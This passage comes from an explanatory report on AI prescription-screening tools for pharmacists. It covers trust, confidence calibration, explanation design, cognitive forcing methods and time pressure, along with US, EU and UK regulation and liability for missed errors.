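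Higher trust would be useful only if it followed the tool's reliability, and in one situation it did not. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong pill, trust rose in the checklist group but fell in the histogram group. Sixteen of the 22 histograms for these bottles showed a spread of colours, which made correct advice look uncertain. One pharmacist said that some red in the plot "made me double check and decreased my confidence for sure". The double check was helpful, but the display also unhelpfully lowered confidence in a correct recommendation.

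When the AI wrongly approved a pill, trust fell further in the histogram group. Kim, Marshall and colleagues suggest that pharmacists saw a solid green bar and judged the mistake more harshly because the tool had seemed certain. That reaction is sensible, since a confident mistake shows that the confidence display is unreliable too. But the pharmacists could react only because the software showed them after every bottle whether they had been right, which a pharmacist at work might never find out.

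Trust also fell more after a mistake than it rose after a success. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a later trial with 50 pharmacists, where trust rose by about 3 points after right advice and fell by about 16 after wrong advice. Both papers call this a negativity bias, but much of the imbalance would arise even if pharmacists weighted all advice equally. Suppose a pharmacist judges a tool by the share of its advice that has been right, and that share is 82 out of 100 so far. One more success raises it by 0.18 percentage points, to 82.18%, while a mistake lowers it by 0.81 points, to 81.19%, which is more than four times as large a change.

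The size of the drop, 16 points, is harder to justify, because after dozens of bottles one mistake should change a running score by only a point or so. The changes did get smaller as the session went on, so the pharmacists' trust became steadier with experience. Mistakes would be rarer and more surprising with a tool that is right 98.5% of the time, and nobody has tested whether each one would reduce trust more.

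### Advice during the task or after the decision

The later trial compared two ways of timing the AI's advice. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with the AI's checklist on the screen throughout, 100 with a pop-up that appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision, and 100 without help. The pop-up prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision. In theory, showing advice this way makes people form their own judgement first and saves them from reading advice they don't need.

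ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Medication Dispensing Errors in Pharmacy Practice With Interpretable Machine Intelligence*, the trial's registry record, gives the trial's purpose as finding out whether timing affects speed, accuracy and trust. Kim, Rowell and colleagues report results only for trust. Syfrah, a website that tracks registered trials, lists reaction time and accuracy among the main outcomes and shows that the registry posted results in November 2025, but it gives no figures. The registry record lists 68 participants, compared with 50 in the paper.

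Trust ratings changed much more after a pop-up, by an average of 15.8 points, than when the advice was visible throughout (6.1 points) or when the pharmacist and the AI agreed and no pop-up appeared (2.8 points). When the AI challenged a correct pill, trust fell by 18 points after a pop-up and by 16 with visible advice. That difference is small, and the paper's counts for the two kinds of wrong advice look swapped, so the figures for each kind are less certain than the overall pattern.

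The pop-ups appeared in 1,031 of the 4,774 decisions that the researchers analysed. In 837 of these, the pharmacist had been right and the AI was wrong, so about four in five pop-ups interrupted a correct decision. The other 194 gave the pharmacist a chance to fix a mistake, but the paper doesn't report how often pharmacists did so.

A better model would reverse that balance. The pharmacists' first decisions were wrong about 5% of the time. If the AI was wrong only 1.5% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the pharmacists', 1,000 bottles would produce about 50 useful pop-ups and 14 false ones. But both would sometimes misidentify look-alike pills, and then no pop-up would appear. Prescription screening is much less promising, because a tool like the one in Seoul raises false flags far more often.

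Results differ on when the AI's advice should appear. Kim, Rowell and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own judgement. In another, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, because they rarely changed their minds once they had decided. Showing the advice later can keep people from copying it, but they have to be willing to reconsider. Lester and colleagues mention an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made better decisions under all three arrangements tested, but learned from the AI only when it gave an explanation without a recommendation.

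### If the confidence figure is wrong

The Michigan trials give little reason to expect that a confidence display would speed up prescription screening, and they don't establish that it helps pharmacists catch wrong advice. The display most clearly affected how much pharmacists trusted the tool from one bottle to the next. It could still help them decide which recommendations to check if the figure is well calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% certain is right about nine times in ten.

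Suppose a pharmacist accepts all advice marked 95% certain and spends two minutes checking anything marked 60%. The table shows what happens when those percentages are accurate and when they are not.

| Certainty shown | Advice that is actually right | Pharmacist's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Accepts 1,000 recommendations | 50 mistakes get through |
| 95% | 80% | Accepts 1,000 recommendations | 200 mistakes get through |
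| 60% | 60% | Checks 100 recommendations | Up to 40 mistakes found, one every 5 minutes |
| 60% | 95% | Checks 100 recommendations | Up to 5 mistakes found, one every 40 minutes |

An overconfident tool is more dangerous than an underconfident one because pharmacists stop checking the advice that most needs checking. An underconfident tool wastes their time and may lead them to ignore its warnings, including the correct ones. Misreading an accurate confidence figure does similar harm, as when a clinician thought 44% certainty was good in a choice between two options.

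Calibration can also fail after a hospital has bought the tool. The pill model can identify only 352 drug products. If a bottle contains any other product, the software still has to choose one of the 352 and may give that choice a high probability. A screening model can make the same kind of mistake with a new drug or an unfamiliar group of patients. A hospital could test for this by having a pharmacist independently check 100 recommendations marked 95% certain. About five should be wrong if the figure is accurate, so 20 mistakes would mean the tool's stated confidence is much too high.

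A well-calibrated confidence figure can still be useless for choosing which recommendations to check. A tool that is right 82% of the time could display "82% certain" beside every recommendation. The figure would be accurate on average, but it would not help the pharmacist find the 18 wrong recommendations in every 100.

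## Designs that fit explanations into the work

A confidence figure is quick to read but gives no reasons. Designers can instead keep the reasons and vary how much of the explanation appears, when, and for which prescriptions. After the think-aloud study, the Bournemouth researchers asked another eight practitioners to draw the explanations they would want. *C-XAI* describes these drawings and presents a design method based on them.

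### What eight practitioners drew

The practitioners, who all had experience of screening prescriptions, met online in two groups of four for about two hours a session. A researcher began by describing how people in the think-aloud study had skipped and misapplied explanations. The practitioners then discussed the mock screening tool, sketched alone for 40 minutes and presented their drawings to the group. The opening talk may have influenced the drawings, since people who have just heard that others find explanations too long will probably draw short ones.

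Most of the drawings reduced the amount of reading. One participant merged a local and a counterfactual explanation into a short written summary, with the full versions one level down. Six of the eight grouped related facts, so that a patient's whole smoking history had one value instead of several. Two wanted a global explanation to hide any fact with less than 15% influence on the model.

Other drawings added signs of quality, such as a mark showing that a medical expert had validated the explanation, the date of each similar past case, or a warning that the patient's record had gaps. Practitioners also wanted to question the tool, for example by asking it to ignore one fact and explain again, or to leave out patients treated before 2010. Two thought complex cases needed more detail and easy ones less.

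The 15% cut-off would shorten a list of 30 facts to six at most, because each remaining fact must have at least 15% of the total influence. But if ten facts had 10% each, the screen would be blank. The cut-off also removes every fact with no influence, and a pharmacist may need to know that kidney function had none because the result was missing. The warning about gaps in the record would alert them to this.

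Grouping has a similar weakness. If one blood result adds 30 points and another subtracts 30, the group shows zero. A mark of expert validation applies to the explanation's design, so it would look the same beside right and wrong advice. It could make pharmacists trust the tool more without helping them decide when to trust it.

### The platelet rejection in one line

Applied to the rejected chemotherapy prescription, these ideas might produce three levels of detail:

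| Level | What the pharmacist sees |
|---|---|
| Always visible | Reject: platelets 60 today, limit 75. Last week: 210. |
| After one click | Blood counts +62 points (platelets +50, neutrophils +12), liver function +5, general fitness −2. Score 85%, average 20%. |
| After another click | Similar past patients with dates, missing results, and the hospital whose records trained the model |

The top line has nine words and takes about two seconds to read at the speed used in the time budget. Reading it on all 240 prescriptions takes nine minutes instead of 80.

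The most useful part of the line is last week's count, although it doesn't explain the model, which may never have used it. The earlier count saves the pharmacist a search of the record and shows a drop of 150 in a week. Chemotherapy can cause that, so the drop doesn't prove a laboratory error, but it gives the pharmacist a reason to ask for a repeat test.

Choosing the right extra fact for each kind of flag could take a pharmacist and a designer a long time, even if the resulting line takes only two seconds to read. For a platelet count, the previous result is an obvious choice. For an anticoagulant, it might be the disease the tool assumed the patient has, since the Seoul system sometimes got this wrong.

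Short reasons don't necessarily change decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to nurses' shifts and gives a brief reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Nurses and shift planners generally liked the reasons, but these had no significant effect on whether they accepted the advice or how confident they felt.

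### Five principles that pull in different directions

*C-XAI* draws five design principles from the sketches and from the errors in the think-aloud study.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | People skip the explanation | A note that several experts used it to judge the advice |
| Challenging habits | People stop noticing familiar explanations | Showing the explanation before the recommendation |
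| Attention guidance | The explanation looks too complex | Colours, or levels of detail that fold away |
| Friction | People rush, or look only for support for their own view | A warning after a very short look at the explanation |
| Training and learning | People misread or mistrust the explanation | Tutorials with examples of wrong interpretations |

The practitioners often drew features that would help them finish sooner. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that people avoid explanations, and proposed friction, which means deliberately making an action harder or slower. Saving time and adding friction can conflict on the same screen. For example, a pharmacist who reads the nine-word line in two seconds, as intended, might then get a warning for reading too fast.

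*C-XAI* acknowledges that people may reject explanations altogether if they feel the software has taken away their freedom to choose. It asks designers to balance ease of use against effectiveness, but gives no rule for doing so.

Giving users more control creates another conflict. One participant wanted to exclude the patient's age from future explanations, which would shorten them but remove the clue that the tool had rejected a prescription because of age. Challenging habits can also work against attention guidance, because pharmacists find information faster when it is always in the same place. The thesis recognises that the note about other experts may lead people to copy those experts by following the advice instead of by reading the explanation.

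The time that friction adds depends mostly on how often the tool interrupts the pharmacist. A 30-second delay on all 240 prescriptions would take two hours, a quarter of the shift. The same delay on 12 flagged prescriptions would take six minutes.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements. A screening tool could do this in several ways:

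- **Forced delay:** the tool withholds its advice for a set time, so the pharmacist starts to form an opinion while waiting.
- **Deciding first:** the pharmacist accepts or rejects the prescription, then sees the advice and can change the decision.
- **Explanation first:** the tool shows the platelet count and the limit before it shows "reject", so the pharmacist can't go straight to the verdict.

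In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested showing people AI advice after a delay, after they had made an initial decision, or only when they pressed a button. For comparison, some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online in the United States. Each person saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases.

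| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Forcing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing methods reduced over-reliance by a quarter, with no clear difference among the three. But when the AI was wrong, people who used these methods still did much worse than people with no AI, and their overall accuracy was no better than that of people given an ordinary explanation.

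The overall result suggests that the forcing methods also made people reject some good advice. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the share of right answers when the AI was right must have been roughly:

- shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
- forcing methods: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. This threshold is very uncertain because the five-point loss could easily be due to chance. Still, it suggests that forcing suits a tool whose flags are mostly false better than one that is nearly always right, unless following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

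People found the forcing methods more complex but didn't like them significantly less overall. The exception was people who enjoy mental effort, who gained the most from the methods but rated them lower than ordinary explanations (3.44 versus 3.75 out of 5). Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert, Riva, who thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare may tolerate friction better than consumers. That is plausible, but some of the Bournemouth pharmacists and doctors, who also had high-stakes jobs, already resented ordinary explanations for slowing them down.

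The benefit may not carry over to clinical judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods did especially poorly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a commentary on a statistics blog, advises caution about any claim that a small nudge has a big effect.

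Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect doctors either. The general practitioners in Goddard's experiment decided first in every case, and they still changed some of their right answers after seeing wrong advice.

Another method is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. However, *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked better. In prescription screening, hiding part of the explanation would often just make pharmacists look for the missing information. For example, a pharmacist who sees "platelets too low" without the number has to open the laboratory results to find it.

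### When time is short

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people AI advice immediately with making them decide before seeing it. Members of the public played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had symptoms and a set of treatment rules, from which players could deduce the right medicine. The AI's explanation was an intermediate step in that deduction. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each alien.

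In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the timers. With the timers, people who saw the advice right away decided faster and followed more wrong advice than those in the other groups. The researchers did not find this difference among people who worked without the timers.

A busy pharmacist therefore faces a harder choice than most experiments on AI advice suggest. When time is short, seeing the advice immediately saves the most time, but people are also more likely to accept its mistakes. Deciding before seeing the advice adds little work in a hospital where a pharmacist already forms an opinion on every prescription, but much more if the tool is meant to spare the pharmacist that work.

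An earlier experiment with 159 people switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. People changed their behaviour when they first encountered the timers and largely kept the new behaviour after the timers disappeared. If pharmacists do the same, they may not read explanations more carefully on a quiet afternoon. This carryover would also complicate any experiment that tests the same pharmacists with and without time pressure, because those who start under pressure may keep rushing in the session without it.

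How much people over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session also predicted how much they over-relied on it in the second. Among people who saw a mixture of advice types, only those who over-relied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without it. Swaroop and colleagues suggest slowing down only the people who over-rely. To identify them, a hospital would have to plant cases with advice it knows is wrong and record how each pharmacist responds, which staff might see as a test of their competence.

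This was a game about aliens, so it is weak evidence of how much time or accuracy a pharmacist would gain or lose. Players had all the information they needed on one screen, while a pharmacist may have to search the record to check advice, and is probably more tempted to skip that search when the queue is long.

### Explanations for some cases only

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing methods only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Designers could limit explanations in the same way, but the tool would then need a rule for picking the cases, and every rule misses some errors.

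| When the explanation appears | What the rule misses |
|---|---|
| The drug or patient is high-risk | Errors with ordinary medicines |
| The tool's confidence is low | Confident mistakes |
| The pharmacist disagrees with the tool | Mistakes that the pharmacist and the tool share |

A rule based on **risk** is the simplest, because a hospital can list the drugs and conditions itself without relying on the model's rating of its own output. Chemotherapy and anticoagulants would be on most lists. The mometasone nasal spray in Shanghai probably wouldn't, so this rule would have missed the children's double doses. A list based on drugs alone would also miss an ordinary medicine that is dangerous for a particular patient, such as someone with failing kidneys.

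**Low confidence.** A rule that shows explanations only when the tool's confidence is low could hide one when the pharmacist needs it. For example, the tool might reject the prescription with the false platelet count with high confidence, because 60 is too low. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a tool with a separate reliability score, which measures how closely a case resembles those the model learned from. For one picture of a skin mark, the tool gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. Adding such a score to the rule would catch some high-confidence mistakes on unfamiliar patients, but not the false platelet count, because it looks like any other low count.

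People also have to understand what a sign of uncertainty means. In the nurse-scheduling study, health staff often misread the displays of uncertainty, which also made them less confident in their decisions. Ventura and colleagues tested several ways of introducing their tool to 418 members of the UK public. People's ratings of individual predictions moved closer to the tool's real performance only when the introduction showed them that small changes to a picture, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the result. Their ratings did not improve over the 15 cases they saw. For a screening tool, a short demonstration of a typical failure might therefore help more than a few days of practice.

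Rating each piece of advice can help doctors, at least with written cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. As a general warning, one group saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. For each case, that group also saw a traffic light and an accuracy score, which the researchers produced by averaging ratings from three different language models. The group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

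That is encouraging, because the doctors could read the traffic light at a glance. But Qazi and colleagues gave both cues to the same people, so the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. Language models can also miss the same errors, so the light will be green if all three treat the false platelet count as correct.

**Disagreement.** Under this rule, the pharmacist decides first and sees an explanation only if the tool reached a different answer. Suppose the tool and the pharmacist would each be wrong on 50 of 1,000 prescriptions. The number of explanations depends on how often they make the same mistakes:

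| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, each with an explanation | about 95 | 50 |
| Mistakes by both, with no explanation | 2 or 3 | 25 |

In practice, the pharmacist and the tool may often make the same mistakes, because both rely on the same record. A pharmacist who believes the false platelet count will agree with the tool and see nothing more. When they disagree, the pharmacist may be right, as was usually the case in the Michigan timing trial.

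Showing explanations rarely might also change how people respond to them. Swaroop and colleagues describe a "scarcity effect", in which people rely more on AI advice if they see it less often. They found it without time pressure but not clearly with it. Their experiment varied the advice and the explanation together, so it doesn't show what happens when pharmacists always get the advice but only sometimes get the explanation. Pharmacists might take a missing explanation to mean that the case is safe. A hospital could make that less likely by also showing explanations for a small random sample of the prescriptions that would otherwise have none.

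### What clinicians have tried

Health professionals have tested few of these designs, and usually outside normal work.

| Design | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of detail that fold away | Three people who had used AI screening tools | They said it helped them find relevant information |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Doctors, veterinary radiologists and members of the public | Mixed effects on accuracy |
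| Pop-up after a disagreement | 50 pharmacists checking pill bottles | Larger changes in trust |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians with written cases | Better diagnostic reasoning |
| Brief reasons | Nurses and shift planners | They liked the reasons, with no clear effect on acceptance |
| Forced delay, or advice on request | Members of the public choosing food | Less over-reliance, no overall gain in accuracy |

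Five of these designs are still proposals: the 15% cut-off, the mark of expert validation, the note about other experts, the warning for fast readers, and showing the explanation before the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes building cognitive forcing into clinical tools, for instance by helping doctors imagine how a case might develop, but doesn't test such a tool.

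The C-XAI method is meant to help a design team choose among these options. It brings together a systems analyst, AI experts, psychologists, designers and the clinicians who will use the tool. They work through four stages:

1. List the decisions that users make and what they want explained.
2. Assess the explanation technique, such as LIME, and predict how people might skip or misapply its results.
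3. Choose design principles to prevent those errors, and build a prototype.
4. Try the prototype with users and revise it.

Six experts in fields such as machine learning and psychology reviewed the method, and the researcher revised it in response. In two design sessions, fourteen people then worked with LIME explanations for a screening tool. They predicted that clinicians would find the numbers complex and misinterpret them. They proposed remedies such as describing a weight of 0.75 as "a high contribution" and highlighting only facts above a 30% threshold, twice the cut-off that the earlier practitioners had suggested.

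The 2024 journal version of *C-XAI* concludes that the evaluation demonstrates the method's potential to help designers. Participants found it useful, but that isn't evidence that it produces better screening decisions. The thesis lists one group of seven under an ordinary user-centred approach and the other under C-XAI, but also says that both groups used C-XAI. It doesn't compare their designs. The designers planned to measure correct decisions and compliance with the AI, but the thesis gives no figures for either. One participant said they still couldn't be sure the designs would work in practice.

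The method also takes a lot of work. The design activity lasted three to four hours and covered one explanation technique for one task. Participants thought a real project would need several sessions just for the technical assessment.

The prototype originally required users to complete a tutorial on the explanations before using the tool. The three people who tested it didn't want to spend time on the tutorial, so the designers moved it to a separate screen that users could open when they wished. The testers also asked for a way to turn the explanation into text and save it in the patient's record. This would save some typing for pharmacists who have to document a query anyway, but they could also save the text without reading it.

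## Rules that count on a professional to review the AI's reasons

An explanation saved in a patient's record shows that the tool gave reasons, but not that a pharmacist read them. The law on medical AI in the United States and the European Union has a similar gap, since neither sets a minimum time for the review. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device if a professional can review the basis for its advice. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it.

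### The US exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, interprets it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing the 2022 version. To stay outside the legal definition of a device, software has to meet four criteria:

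1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

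Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, thought it added conditions that were not in the law. The revision was meant to loosen the rules. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger consider unusual for changes of this size.

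The fourth criterion affects what a screening tool has to show. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should give the professional the relevant facts about the patient, and what is known and unknown, so that they can apply their own judgement. A rule-based alert can do this easily by showing the platelet count, the limit and any missing results. This would be harder for the Seoul system's model, because it records only the probability that a pharmacist would intervene.

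A language model's written rationale is harder to classify. It may quote the drug's label and the patient's kidney result even if neither caused the flag. A pharmacist can check both, and so can review a medical argument for the advice without learning how the model reached it. Such an argument may well satisfy the law, and it is arguably what a pharmacist needs most.

National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) also reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment instead of offering several options. A screening tool that displays only "reject" might benefit, depending on how the FDA classifies its advice.

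The FDA's exemption generally doesn't cover advice for time-critical decisions, because a professional whose patient could deteriorate within minutes may have no time to consider other information and is more likely to follow the software. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists time-critical use among the claims that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight.

This reasoning would also apply to a pharmacist with a long queue, but the rule apparently doesn't. The FDA looks at the decision the software is intended for, and most chemotherapy prescriptions can wait while a pharmacist checks a blood result. A hospital that allows ten minutes for the check and one that allows 40 seconds can therefore use the same exempt product. The exemption depends on whether the software makes a review possible, and the manufacturer doesn't control how many pharmacists the hospital employs.

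Hospitals must still follow the Medicare rule that a pharmacist should review each medication order before the first dose, whether or not the FDA regulates the software. That rule doesn't specify how long the review should take either.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires oversight rather than exempting tools that have it. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs this assessment, so many screening tools would be high-risk.

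Article 14 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

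A pharmacist could reasonably argue that "support" includes enough time to check a flag. But the Act doesn't specify how many minutes, and a hospital could argue that training sessions and a telephone helpline are support enough. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since the Australian students who followed a faulty prescribing tool had been warned that it was sometimes wrong.

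The Act's duties for AI in medical devices do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to August 2, 2028. A hospital that buys a screening tool now could still be using it on either date, so it makes sense to ask the supplier how the tool will meet Article 14.

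### What Britain's commission recommended

The UK is still designing its rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on AI. The commission's report, *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, 2026), came out on September 10, 2026. It covers accountability and clinical practice as well as device safety.

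*Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the commission's view that health professionals' responsibilities when they use AI are unclear and need to be clarified. The commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says that a contract between a manufacturer and a hospital should set out the risk controls each has promised. The commission thought this could keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. For a screening tool, the manufacturer might promise a maximum rate of false flags, and the hospital might promise enough pharmacist time to check them.

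The commission also recommended that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other. HSSIB, which investigates patient-safety problems in England's health service, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) and notes that the advice would cover design, development and testing. If the MHRA took the recommendation seriously, a manufacturer might have to test explanations on pharmacists who are dealing with a queue and a ringing phone, rather than rely on a panel of experts to approve the wording in a meeting.

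Many AI products reach British hospitals with little outside scrutiny. According to HTN, the commission found that manufacturers register many of them as Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, on their own declaration. The commission thought some might need more oversight before hospitals use them.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA has promised draft guidance by the end of December on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices after release, and that in 2027 it will start consulting on which software counts as a device and how to classify it. Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law, so pharmacists'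 responsibilities are about as unclear as they were before the report.

### Who is liable for a missed error

Pharmacists worry about becoming a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for a failure that others were better placed to prevent. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, reports that Mark DasGupta, a director of the association, warned of this at a trade show in October. The association represents pharmacists and so has an interest in limiting their liability, but others share the concern.

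The commission recognised the same risk. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, agreed with the commission that professionals should not be accountable for risks they "cannot realistically manage". But she was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations for updating product liability law, which determines when a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a faulty product. The commission's remit had included the distribution of legal liability, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026).

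People who responded to the commission's call for evidence disagreed about who should be liable. Patient Safety Learning reports that some wanted the healthcare provider to be liable because it chose to use the system, while others preferred the manufacturer because it built and maintains it. Many wanted to divide liability according to the circumstances.

Dividing liability between the pharmacist and the AI company could be slow and expensive. Keystone Law's *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy* points out that an injured patient might sue only the pharmacist. The pharmacist and their indemnifier, which covers the cost of claims, would then have to decide whether to pursue the AI company for a share. That company may have better lawyers and will certainly know more about the software.

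There is little case law on liability. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes, which write notes from conversations with patients, calls liability "complex and largely uncharted", as quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted*. The article says the clinician or their employer will probably be liable for mistakes for now. Scribes do a different job from prescription-screening tools, but they also depend on a busy professional to check their output.

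Suppose a tool wrongly advises approving a full anticoagulant dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The explanation shows that the kidney result was missing, but the pharmacist, who has 40 seconds, doesn't open it and approves the dose, and the patient bleeds. The manufacturer can say that the warning was available, and the hospital can say that its policy required a pharmacist to read it. Both defenses depend on a review that the hospital's staffing made unlikely.

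In England, an employer is normally liable for its staff's negligence at work, and a hospital can also be directly liable for running an unsafe system. So the pharmacist might never pay damages personally, but the professional regulator could still investigate them. Keystone Law identifies over-reliance on AI output as a key regulatory risk. Lack of time doesn't automatically excuse a pharmacist's mistake, though it may help to explain it.

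### What pharmacists report

The Royal College of Pharmacy surveyed pharmacists about AI in March 2026 and published the results on July 1. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) reports that 104 of the 141 respondents (74%) had some concern about AI tools and 69 (49%) felt positive about using AI in pharmacy, so at least 32 respondents were both concerned and positive.

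Ninety respondents had used AI at work, mostly for administration. Only 33 of them had used it to check for drug interactions or contraindications, and 32 had used it for clinical decision support. Most of the survey's respondents therefore answered without experience of prescription-screening tools.

Of the 104 with concerns, 96 worried about errors and false information, and 75 about a lack of training. Of the 51 non-users, 33 gave unclear governance or accountability as a reason for not using AI. The reported results don't cover how much time pharmacists had to check an AI's output.

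The sample was small and self-selected. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on the 74%. Self-selection could cause a much larger error, because pharmacists who are worried or enthusiastic about AI are more likely to answer. Eighty respondents worked in hospitals and only three in community pharmacies, so the survey gives some idea of what interested hospital pharmacists think and almost none of what community pharmacists think.

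Professional bodies have responded with guidance, including the Pharmacists' Defence Association, which published its own in August (Marshall, 2026, *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance*). More guidance may not solve the problem, though. The Pharmaceutical Journal called for clarity about responsibilities more than 18 months before the commission did, and several sets of guidance appeared in between (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*).

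### Where the saved time goes

One way pharmacists could be trapped is through higher targets. If a tool halves the time per prescription, a manager may expect twice as many prescriptions and leave no more time to check the tool's advice. At the speeds in the Chinese crossover study, the hospital's choice would have these effects on an eight-hour shift spent only on screening:

| Arrangement | Prescriptions | Time spent screening | Flags to judge |
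|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 206 | 480 minutes | – |
| Tool, same workload | 206 | 231 minutes | 74 |
| Tool, target raised to fill the shift | 428 | 480 minutes | 155 |

The pharmacist gains more than four hours if the workload stays the same, but with the higher target they gain no time and have to judge twice as many flags. Even if each prescription contained only one drug, they would also handle more than 400 orders per shift, the range in which the risk of error was highest in Houston.

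Supporters of AI expect the time it saves to go to patients. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, describes an opportunity to free clinicians' time for "the essentially human aspects of their work". Pharmacists could use that time to ask patients which medicines they really take at home, which may reveal errors that no screening tool can find in the record.

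Both outcomes are possible, and the crossover study can't show which is more likely because its pharmacists were reviewing old prescriptions. In a French hospital that can review only some of its prescriptions, a higher target could protect patients who now get no review. The risk is greatest in a hospital that already screens everything and uses the tool to justify employing fewer pharmacists, because its safety plan depends on the pharmacist time it would be cutting.

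Before buying the tool, a hospital could decide how to divide the time it expects the tool to save among screening more prescriptions, seeing patients and checking the tool. After six months, it can compare the staff rota with that plan.

### Review in stages

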